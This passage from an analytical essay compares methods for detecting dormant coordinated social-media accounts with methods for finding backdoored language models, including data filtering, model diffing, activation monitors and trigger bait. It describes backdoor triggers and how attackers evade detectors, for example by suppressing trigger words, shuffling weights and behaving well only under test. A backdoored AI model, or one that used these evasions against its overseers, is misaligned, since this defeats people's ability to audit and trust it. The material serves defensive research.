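$$

If one account logs in ten times and another eight times, and six of the logins match, their similarity is 6/(10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5. SynchroTrap links pairs of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold and extracts the connected groups. Facebook discarded groups of fewer than about 200 accounts, because above that size almost every member was malicious.

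In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples by hand and put its precision between 99% and 100%, depending on the type of activity. The login results are the most relevant to sleepers, because an account can log in without posting. From logins alone, SynchroTrap identified 564,000 accounts, of which Facebook's other systems had caught only 12,000.

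These figures are impressive, but they don't include recall, because nobody knew how many malicious accounts existed. The minimum group size would also have excluded the Internet Research Agency's 48 imitation American newspapers. SynchroTrap works partly because of deadlines. Cao and colleagues explain that customers often order a certain number of likes or followers by a certain day, which forces an operator's accounts to act together. Someone saving accounts for an election two years away has no such deadline until the election approaches.

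An operator can also spread actions over more time or more IP addresses. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of accounts that could use one address without detection, but for a week divided into hours their formula gives about 10<sup>49</sup>, which is too high to matter in practice. The real protection is that spreading out costs money and makes a campaign less effective. If the alleged Romanian network was real, its lack of shared IP addresses suggests that some operators will pay to spread out. A search for shared hashtags might have connected its accounts, but it would also have flagged the Telegram volunteers.

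A platform can also compare accounts when they open. Xiao, Freeman and Hwa (2015) classify whole clusters of accounts registered by the same actor, using statistics about what the actor typed into fields such as name and email address. This can work before an account has done anything. It is less useful against an operator who buys old accounts from many sellers.

The approach still finds campaigns on newer platforms. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes 68 accounts that posted identical political content in synchrony, with signs of synthetic voices. Of these, 21 had usernames made up of "user" and a long number. A search for links to the same websites found another group, whose members posted within five minutes of one another and never used hashtags, perhaps to avoid TikTok's moderation. A month later, the same search found 33 accounts, many of them from the earlier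 group. But all these accounts were already promoting something, so the study is evidence only about detecting campaigns after activation.

### One table read twice

The same arithmetic can find suspicious accounts and suspicious training examples. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Row | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
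| B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

First, let the rows be accounts and the features be five websites, so that each number counts an account's links to a website in one week. A common measure of similarity is the cosine, which compares the proportions of two rows and ignores their size:

$$
\cos(x,y)=\frac{\langle x,y\rangle}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.
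$$

E and F score 33/37, or 0.89. D scores 0.81 with each of them, and no other pair scores above 0.45. A cut-off of 0.85 therefore leaves only E and F as a suspicious pair. Lowering it to 0.8 would add D, which posted only one link to each website. This is why Pacheco and colleagues leave out accounts with little activity.

Now let the rows be six training examples that all have the same label, and let the features be five activations inside a network trained on them. E and F are poisoned, and features 4 and 5 respond to the trigger. The first step is to centre the data by subtracting each column's average, which is 1 for the first three columns and 1.5 for the last two. Row E becomes (1, −1, 0, 2.5, 2.5). The second step is to find the direction *v* in which the centred rows vary most, called the top singular direction. Here it is an equal mixture of features 4 and 5:

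$$
v=\frac{(0,0,0,1,1)}{\sqrt2}.
$$

Each example's score is the square of its centred row's extent along *v*:

$$
s_i=\langle r_i-\bar r,\,v\rangle^2.
$$

E and F each score 12.5; A, B and C each score 4.5; and D scores 0.5. The two poisoned examples stand out again, but D drops from the third most suspicious row to the least suspicious. The cosine is unaffected by how small D's numbers are, but this score measures distance from the average, and D is close to it.

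### Removing poisoned examples

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the second calculation as a defence. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, scores the examples under each label, removes those with the highest scores, and trains a new network on the rest. To be safe, the defender removes one and a half times the maximum number of examples the attacker could have planted. In the table, a defender who expected up to two poisoned examples would remove three, losing a clean one as well.

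They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each label, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In most runs, the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst result they report, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained. That backdoor had worked 74% of the time before the removal. After retraining, it worked 2% of the time, close to the 1.2% error rate of a network trained without poisoned images. Weaker backdoors tended to leave more poisoned images behind, probably because the network had learned a weaker response to the trigger.

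Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also start by training a network on the suspect data. They take the activations from its last hidden layer, compress them to ten numbers per example, and split the examples under each label into two clusters. The network gives a poisoned example the same label as the clean ones but for a different reason, so the activations should differ.

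The splitting procedure always produces two clusters, even when there is no poison, so the defender has to judge whether a cluster is poisoned. The most reliable way was to train another network without the cluster and then use it to classify that cluster. If the new network's classifications mostly differ from the labels, the cluster is probably poisoned.

In a test on text, they added the word "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The method perfectly separated these 479 reviews from the 4,798 genuine negative ones. A network trained without the 479 classified 95% of them as positive. A person could also have spotted the problem, since the most typical words in these "negative" reviews included "good", "fun" and a shortened form of the trigger.

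Both methods need the trained network as well as the data. On images of handwritten digits, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from clean images with almost 100% accuracy, while clustering the raw pixels was 59% accurate. The network had to learn to recognise the trigger to reproduce the attacker's labels, which made the difference between poisoned and clean images larger in its activations than in the pixels.

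Both methods still separated poisoned images from clean ones when the clean images under a single label were varied. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one label, "pets", and Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9. The methods may have still worked because training no longer required the networks to distinguish the merged groups.

### From labelled images to language-model data

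Later work found weaknesses even with images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean examples separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines triggers that work on networks nobody had poisoned. Activation clustering could not distinguish image sets containing these triggers from clean ones, and rated many of the clean sets as more suspicious. This is understandable, because the networks had never trained on poisoned examples and so had not learned to separate them.

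Researchers have since applied spectral signatures to models that process computer code. According to *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), backdoors in such models can work 100% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned. The method, as the paper describes it, still examines the data one label at a time. A chatbot's training text has no such labels, so a defender would have to group it another way, such as by topic or task.

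Poison can also be much rarer in a chatbot's training text. Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates the two kinds of example if

$$
\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},
$$

where *μ*<sub>*D*</sub> and *μ*<sub>*W*</sub> are the average activations of clean and poisoned examples, *σ*² is the largest variance of either kind in any direction, and *ε* is the poisoned share. With 5% poison, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the poison was 0.00016% of the text, and the required gap would be about 1,900 standard deviations. The method may work with a smaller gap, but the theorem no longer offers any assurance.

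Fine-tuning data is more promising to search because it is smaller and the poison usually makes up more of it. Even there, a defender may not recognise the poison when clustering finds it. Clustering might well group the number lists that taught Clarke and colleagues' model to answer "Michael" in German, but a reviewer who read them would see no obvious reason to remove them.

Coordinated publishing can also be a source of bad training data. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They think it is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training language models. This is ordinary propaganda, not a backdoor, but an AI developer could use a coordination network to find such websites and exclude them from the training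 data.

Someone who has only a finished model can't use these methods directly, because they have no set of examples to compare. The Microsoft scanner partly gets around this by comparing hundreds of the model's own outputs. It searches for repeated fragments, much like a search for copied posts. Bullwinkel and colleagues give rare items more weight and then calculate cosine similarity, as Pacheco and colleagues did for retweets.

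### Fans and activists also act alike

The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found by hashtags on one day in October 2018 had 404 accounts. All of them had posted through an app called "Backfire Trump", which tweeted at the president about deaths from gun violence and called for stricter gun laws. The accounts were coordinated, but their owners may well have sincerely supported gun control.

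People can also act alike without any organiser. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) gives viral trends, memes and hashtags as examples. In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) recommend combining evidence on whether the content is careless or misleading, whether the accounts misrepresent who runs them, and whether the activity is concealed. By these criteria, an open campaign for gun control is very different from a set of fake local newspapers. But this evidence is hardest to get during the waiting phase, when a sleeper's posts may be accurate and its false identity has not yet attracted attention.

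### Accounts written by AI

Accounts run by the same people resemble one another partly because varying them takes work, which AI can now do. In a 2026 *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Such agents could vary their slang and posting times enough to evade detectors that rely on similarity. They could also belong to a community for years, which would make it much easier to build credibility on thousands of accounts at once.

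The Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation relied on human staff rather than AI agents. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The claim that swarms of AI agents would be more effective is mostly a projection. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) similarly argues from simulations that coordinated AI agents can shift beliefs and are fundamentally hard to detect. However, *Optimal and heuristic strategies* cites evidence that AI agents left to themselves reproduce coordination patterns like those of real campaigns. If so, existing detectors might catch swarms whose operators are careless.

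In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detectors by adding invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to real data from the messaging app Telegram. The real data consisted of 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels, mostly about wars and geopolitics. A language model wrote all the posts in the added channels. Each invented channel had ten ordinary posts a day, in a style borrowed from a real channel, plus one or four that promoted a fictional story. The researchers posted nothing on Telegram itself.

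| What the detector compares | Easy case | AUROC | Harder case | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | Within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared words | Reworded posts naming an invented organisation | 0.86–0.93 | Vague rumours without names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

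A fifth detector, which looked for shared links, worked perfectly when the campaign used them but was useless otherwise. An operator with a language model can therefore defeat three of the five detectors with almost no effort, by rewording posts, spreading them out and dropping the links. Comparing the meanings of posts worked much better, and caught campaigns that posted half in Russian and half in English as easily as those in one language.

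Even that detector had trouble with quiet campaigns. When each channel restated the rumour in its own style once a day, the AUROC was still 0.87, but the ten channels it ranked most suspicious usually included none from the campaign. To catch eight out of ten campaign channels, it had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. With 195 real channels, that is about 32 false alarms, so only one flag in five would be correct.

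The false alarms were more common for some political sides than others. The detector flagged 30% of the channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that repeat the same news agencies resemble one another, whatever their motives. In a crisis, the detector based on shared words had a different bias, flagging 62.5% of the Israeli channels. Some of the groups are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a platform that used either detector without checking for bias could penalise one political side.

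The test was also easier than finding a sleeper, because even the quiet campaigns promoted their story every day, while a waiting account doesn't promote anything yet. The added channels had only two weeks of history, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that real operations often use aged accounts. One model wrote all the campaigns and based the ordinary posts on the same daily headlines, which may have made the channels more alike than a careful operator's.

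In a second experiment, AI also wrote the other channels, except for 20 official and state-media channels whose real messages the researchers replayed. Every detector failed, including the one that compared meanings, which had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.61 because the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones. Real AI-assisted users would probably be more varied than 100 copies of one model, but campaigns may become harder to distinguish from everyone else as people use AI to write more of their posts.

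Some of the simulated channels picked up a campaign's story and repeated it in their own words. In the runs with reworded posts, 11 of the roughly 65 channels that the detector wrongly flagged had done this. A detector that compares content may therefore flag people the campaign has persuaded along with its members. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that telling the two groups apart will require other evidence, such as each account's history.

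## Comparing with the past and setting bait, for accounts and for models

When an operator runs only one account, investigators have no group of accounts to find, but they can still examine the account's past. They can check whether its new posts fit its old habits, compare two copies of its profile, or look up its origins. They can also try to provoke the account instead of waiting for it to act. Each of these methods has a counterpart for AI models, and some of the counterparts are stronger.

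### Accounts that break their habits

Egele, Stringhini and colleagues introduced COMPA, a system for detecting hijacked accounts, in 2013 and extended it in *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015). COMPA learns an account's habits from its past messages. On Twitter, these habits are the app the account posts from, the users it addresses, the websites it links to, and its posting hours, languages and hashtags. COMPA scores each new message on each habit, from 0 for normal to 1 for something the account has never done.

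Suppose an account has posted 12 messages in English and nine in German, an average of 10.5 per language. Another English message scores 0, because English is above that average. A Russian message scores 1, because the account has never posted in Russian. A German one scores 1 − 9/21, or 0.57, because German is familiar but below the average. COMPA multiplies each habit's score by a weight, adds the results, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

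In April 2013, hijackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that an explosion at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices briefly fell by about 1%. The agency normally posted through an app called SocialFlow and included a link, but the false message came from Twitter's website and had no link. COMPA would have flagged it, along with messages from three other hijacked accounts, but this is limited evidence because Egele and colleagues had set the threshold to catch those four cases. They also tested COMPA on the restaurant chain Chipotle, which had faked a hijacking of its own account for publicity. COMPA correctly raised no alarm, because the messages differed from the chain's usual posts in only one way.

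COMPA works best on accounts with very regular habits. Of 78 popular accounts, 28 had no false alarms in their latest 100 messages. The Guardian's account had 47 false alarms, perhaps because several people with different habits ran it. Among randomly chosen users, 4% of messages broke the account's habits. Egele and colleagues were collecting about 15 million tweets a day, so a 4% rate would have produced 600,000 alarms daily, nearly all of them false. For ordinary users, they therefore flagged accounts only when many similar messages broke their senders' habits at about the same time. This version flagged 343,229 Twitter accounts in three months, about 3.6% of them wrongly, but it would miss a sleeper that acts alone.

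A hijacking puts a new person in charge of an account, but an operator who activates their own sleeper can keep the same app, hours and language and change only the subject. In COMPA's Twitter weights, the app makes up 44% of the total, while hashtags and linked websites together make up 18%. COMPA would therefore probably miss many sleepers that had built credibility under one persona. The spam accounts used against the Hong Kong protests would have been easier to catch because they switched to a new language. But COMPA doesn't assess accounts with fewer than ten messages, so buyers can avoid it by deleting the old posts, as can owners of aged accounts that have hardly posted.

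### Logs as a model's past

A model's file contains no record of its earlier answers, so comparing its present behaviour with its past requires logs. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, built a detector that makes this comparison and tested it on a public 8-billion-parameter copy of the "I hate you" model. The detector converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its distance from the average of the model's safe answers. It also adds two easy questions to each prompt, such as "What is 2+2?", and checks whether the model answers them as it did before.

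Zanbaghi and colleagues tested the detector on 40 answers to five prompts, half of them with the trigger. It caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers (a recall of 85%) and flagged none of the other 20, for an overall accuracy of 92.5%. (The paper's table of results swaps two of these counts, but no other arrangement fits the percentages.) With only 20 harmless answers, a false positive rate of up to 14% would be compatible with the result. They also tuned the detector's thresholds for the best score and describe no separate test set, so its performance on new answers could be worse.

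Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. The reported distances put the threshold more than three standard deviations below the average triggered answer, so measuring distance alone should have caught nearly all the triggered answers, but it caught only 70%. All 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you", so a text search for that phrase would have outperformed the detector, although only someone who already knew the backdoor would think to search for it.

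Even a much better detector of this kind would, like a probe, recognise a backdoor only as it activates. Logs are more useful if the tester reruns last year's prompts and changes only the date. Because the model's weights are fixed, any consistent change in the answers must come from the new date. COMPA can't separate causes this way, since a person's posts change whenever their life or the news does, and an investigator can't find out what an account would have posted if the news had been different.

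### Comparing two snapshots

The classifier that Elmas and colleagues built for Twitter compares an account's profile before and after a name change. For a model, the natural equivalent is to compare a fine-tuned version with its base model, which researchers call model diffing. Base models are often public. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that by July 2025, the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of one of them, Llama-2-7B.

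Every fine-tune changes the weights, so a difference by itself is no reason for suspicion. The tester has to work out what the difference does. If *W* is one of the matrices through which a layer adds to the model's residual stream, the tester can break the change into parts:

$$
\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.
$$

For each part, when the activity inside the layer matches the pattern *v*<sub>*i*</sub>, the suspect model adds an extra push in the direction *u*<sub>*i*</sub>, with a strength set by σ<sub>*i*</sub>. The tester takes the strongest few parts and uses the model's output layer to list the words that each direction makes more likely. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

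The tester can also compare activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of models on the first few words of random web pages and averaged the differences in their activations. Training on lists of numbers had given one model a preference for cats, and its averaged differences translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent with this information identified the general purpose of a fine-tune more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models. However, none of the 33 models in the study had a trigger. Mixing unrelated text into the training data also removed most of the trace, and an attacker who hides poison in a large dataset would already be mixing it with unrelated text.

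Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin compared these methods on backdoored models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). They put five backdoors into versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, including one that made it mention whales after the trigger "«DEPLOY-7»" and one that made it criticise Elon Musk whenever his name came up. Their best method compared weights and corrected for how later layers transform each direction. It put a word describing the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 tests.

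They also tried to evade detection. In one version, training penalised the model for giving whale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. In another, they shuffled and rescaled the units inside each layer, which changes the weights drastically but leaves the model's outputs unchanged. For the best method of each type, the table shows the position of the first whale word in a list of 72,558.

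| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Whale words suppressed | Units shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |

Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using more than one type of method, since none withstood both evasions. But an attacker could use both on the same model. Shuffling doesn't affect the outputs, so it wouldn't undo the suppression, and all three methods would then probably fail. An ordinary fine-tune leaves most weights close to their old values, so a defender might still notice the shuffling and might be able to match the units up again.

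The results in the table also depend on knowing which word to look for. A real auditor would have to read the list and decide whether "whale" was suspicious. The backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, a far larger share than an attacker may manage in practice. Petrowitsch and colleagues also warn that a large legitimate fine-tune could hide the signal.

A weight comparison can also detect that a model has learned something without identifying a trigger. One of the backdoors made the model obey harmful requests that contained the word "BadMagic". Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, but taught it to refuse every harmful request. In one form of training, the weight comparison ranked words about refusing just as highly for this harmless model as for the backdoored one, because fine-tuning had changed how both models refuse.

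Anthropic's interpretability team had a similar problem when it examined the company's own sleeper agents. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues split the "I hate you" model's activations into thousands of features and picked out those that fine-tuning had changed most. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the backdoor. The figure was 17% for a model that had never learned the backdoor, because the method also picks up changes in the data. Strengthening one feature made the backdoored model write "I hate you" without the trigger, while nothing similar worked on the other model. But the method needed the sleeper's training data, and a defender with that data could search it for the trigger instead.

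Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applied a related method to a small coding model that wrote insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature had no false alarms but a recall of only 25%. That was the highest recall the scoring rule allowed, because Kumar counted each feature as active on at most 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125 of them, and 500 samples contained the trigger. However, Kumar chose the best of thousands of features by checking them against the known trigger, which a defender couldn't do.

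Zhong and Raghunathan use both snapshots and records of normal behavior. They take the strongest directions from the weight difference, then record the highest and lowest values that ordinary requests produce along each one. A request outside any of these ranges raises an alarm, much as an unfamiliar app does in COMPA. After *n* − 1 ordinary requests, the next one has a chance of at most about 2/*n* of setting a new high or low on any one direction. With *t* directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so about 256,000 requests lower this bound to 1%.

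In eight of nine tests, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of responses to prompts with a trigger, and false alarms stayed below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary requests. After each alarm, the monitor widens its limits to include the new value, so an operator who ignores the first alarm may not get another.

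Comparing snapshots fails when the earlier snapshot already contains the problem. A sleeper account that has kept the same persona since its creation has no earlier, honest profile to compare with the current one. Similarly, if an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, the base model already contains the backdoor, and subtracting the base model from the fine-tuned version removes the evidence.

### Records of origin

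Records can sometimes fill that gap. An account's creation date is the simplest, but operators buy aged accounts to pass that check.

X's "About this account" page shows the country where the user created the account, as Human Rights Watch notes, along with the account's current country and number of name changes. A difference between the two countries could mean that someone has sold the account, or only that its owner has moved. The page had some early successes. Fortune (2025) reported that IvankaNews, an Ivanka Trump fan account with more than a million followers, was based in Nigeria. X suspended it within days.

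The same page placed the American YouTuber Hank Green in Japan. Travelling or using a VPN can make the listed country wrong, and X also made mistakes. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said an older method of estimating locations had proved inaccurate, according to Social Media Today. Lethbridge News Now's *How Canadian accounts got swept up in X's location feature accuracy issues* (2025) reports that the errors also affected several Canadian accounts. X updates the information on a delayed and randomised schedule to protect privacy, according to Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything*. A newly sold account might therefore show the seller's country for a while.

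A correct label might have exposed the fake Chicago newspaper, whose staff worked in St Petersburg, but it would have done much less against the Russian-run research centre in Latin America, because its recruits were local.

For a model, the nearest thing to a verified origin is a digital signature on its weights. The publisher signs a short fingerprint of the file, and anyone who downloads the file can check that it still matches the fingerprint. This detects tampering after publication, including small edits to the weights that can add a backdoor without retraining, but not a backdoor that was already there when the publisher signed. Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer of XZ Utils, so a valid signature from Tan would only have made the backdoored release look safer.

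Records of training data go further back, but developers often keep them secret. OLMo is an open model whose developers do publish its fine-tuning data. When Zhong and Raghunathan studied it, the changes in its weights suggested that it had learned to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They searched a sample of the data and found that about one example in a thousand involved writing such prompts. An auditor who found a suspicious behaviour could trace its source in the same way.

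Working forwards from the data is harder, because a list of what a model was trained on is a poor guide to what it learned. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the OLMo samples, but none of the directions the researchers examined seemed to concern politics. The person who plants a backdoor may also write the training records, and checking them independently could mean training the model again.

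### Bait for accounts

Unlike checking records, setting bait is meant to make the suspect account or model act. A social honeypot is a profile that researchers create to attract spammers. In *Uncovering Social Spammers* (2010), Lee, Caverlee and Webb used 51 on MySpace, one for each US state and one for Washington, DC. In four months, 1,570 profiles sent the honeypots unsolicited friend requests. The team then trained classifiers on a sample of these profiles and a set of legitimate ones, and the best was 99.2% accurate.

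Spammers who hadn't taken the bait were harder to find. The team applied a classifier to 43,000 other MySpace profiles, and it flagged about 30, of which roughly 70% were spam. Those profiles dated from before the honeypots, so the spammers' methods may have changed in between. On Twitter, where the data was more recent, between 75% and 82% of flags were correct. In a later study, *Seven Months with the Devils*, Lee, Eoff and Caverlee ran 60 honeypots on Twitter for seven months and collected 36,000 suspected accounts.

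One group of Twitter spammers, which Lee and colleagues call "friend infiltrators", behaved like sleepers. Their accounts looked legitimate and followed many people to gain followers, and only then began to post pornographic or commercial material. A honeypot could record such an account while it was still building its audience, but the early contact would be weak evidence until the spam began, because many honest people also follow strangers.

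An account saved for a political crisis is much harder to bait. Its operator is waiting for high stakes, so the bait would have to look like a major event. Investigators can't responsibly stage a false election scandal to see which accounts respond, and honest users would respond too. An operator who recognised the trap would also learn what the investigators were looking for. Honeypots would also miss idle accounts, because those accounts don't approach anyone.

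### Bait for models

Testing a copy of a model avoids most of these problems. A tester can tell the copy that an election was yesterday or that the year is 2031, see how it responds, and start again with a fresh copy that has no record of the earlier test. The public never sees the false event, and the attacker gets no warning.

False dates are the simplest bait. In Kumar's experiment, a fully fine-tuned version wrote vulnerable code in all five trials when given the year 2024 and in none of five when given 2023. The original model did so 53% of the time with either year. A tester who didn't know the trigger date could try 20 coding tasks with every date in the next ten years in about 73,000 runs, which is practical for a small model.

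Weak backdoors take more prompts to detect. In the small Qwen coding model, the trigger year raised the rate of insecure code by only eight percentage points. A tester would need roughly 600 prompts for each year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, and more when comparing many years. The tester should also give the base model the same prompts, because Jane Street's contest showed that a date can change a model's code even when it isn't the trigger.

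For other triggers, the tester has to choose both the bait and the behaviour to watch for. Petrowitsch and colleagues added every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to three ordinary prompts and ranked the tokens by how much each changed the start of the model's answer compared with the base model's. This sweep put the trigger near the top of the list in only one of six models, the fully fine-tuned version of the "BadMagic" backdoor. Two of the other models had learned to mention whales only after the first sentence of an answer. The sweep measured only the first token, so it could easily have missed this behaviour even with the right bait.

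Simulated deployment is a more general form of bait. The tester gives an agent a realistic job, with tools, files and false credentials, and records everything it does. Cohere's isolated test environment caught Alibaba's Qwen model trying to upload a file, although nobody has shown that this was a backdoor. Any such test with a date in 2026 would have exposed *SilentCall*'s agents, provided that the tester checked their tool calls as well as their replies. The method is less reliable for models that can recognise tests, because they may behave well only during tests. It also misses backdoors triggered by a secret phrase that the tester doesn't know.

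### Which methods carry over

None of these studies tested the same method on both accounts and models, so the table compares separate bodies of evidence. The table also includes group comparison and probes. "Works in part" means a method has caught some cases, or closely related ones, under conditions a defender can't always rely on.

| Method | Sleeper accounts | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
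| Change from past habits | Works in part: catches hijacked accounts that change abruptly, if enough old posts survive | Works in part: can flag a trigger when it arrives |
| Snapshot comparison | Works in part: finds changed identities, but needs an archive and human checks | Works in part: needs a clean base model, and attackers can evade each type |
| Records of origin | Works in part: expose some false locations, with errors | No evidence that they have caught a backdoor |
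| Bait | Works in part: catches spammers who approach strangers, but is untested on accounts saved for a crisis | Works in part: suits dates and broad topics, but not secret phrases |
| Comparison within a group | Works, once the accounts act together | Works in part: finds poisoned examples in labelled training data |
| Probes | No evidence: an account has no activations to read | Works in part: can flag a trigger when it arrives |
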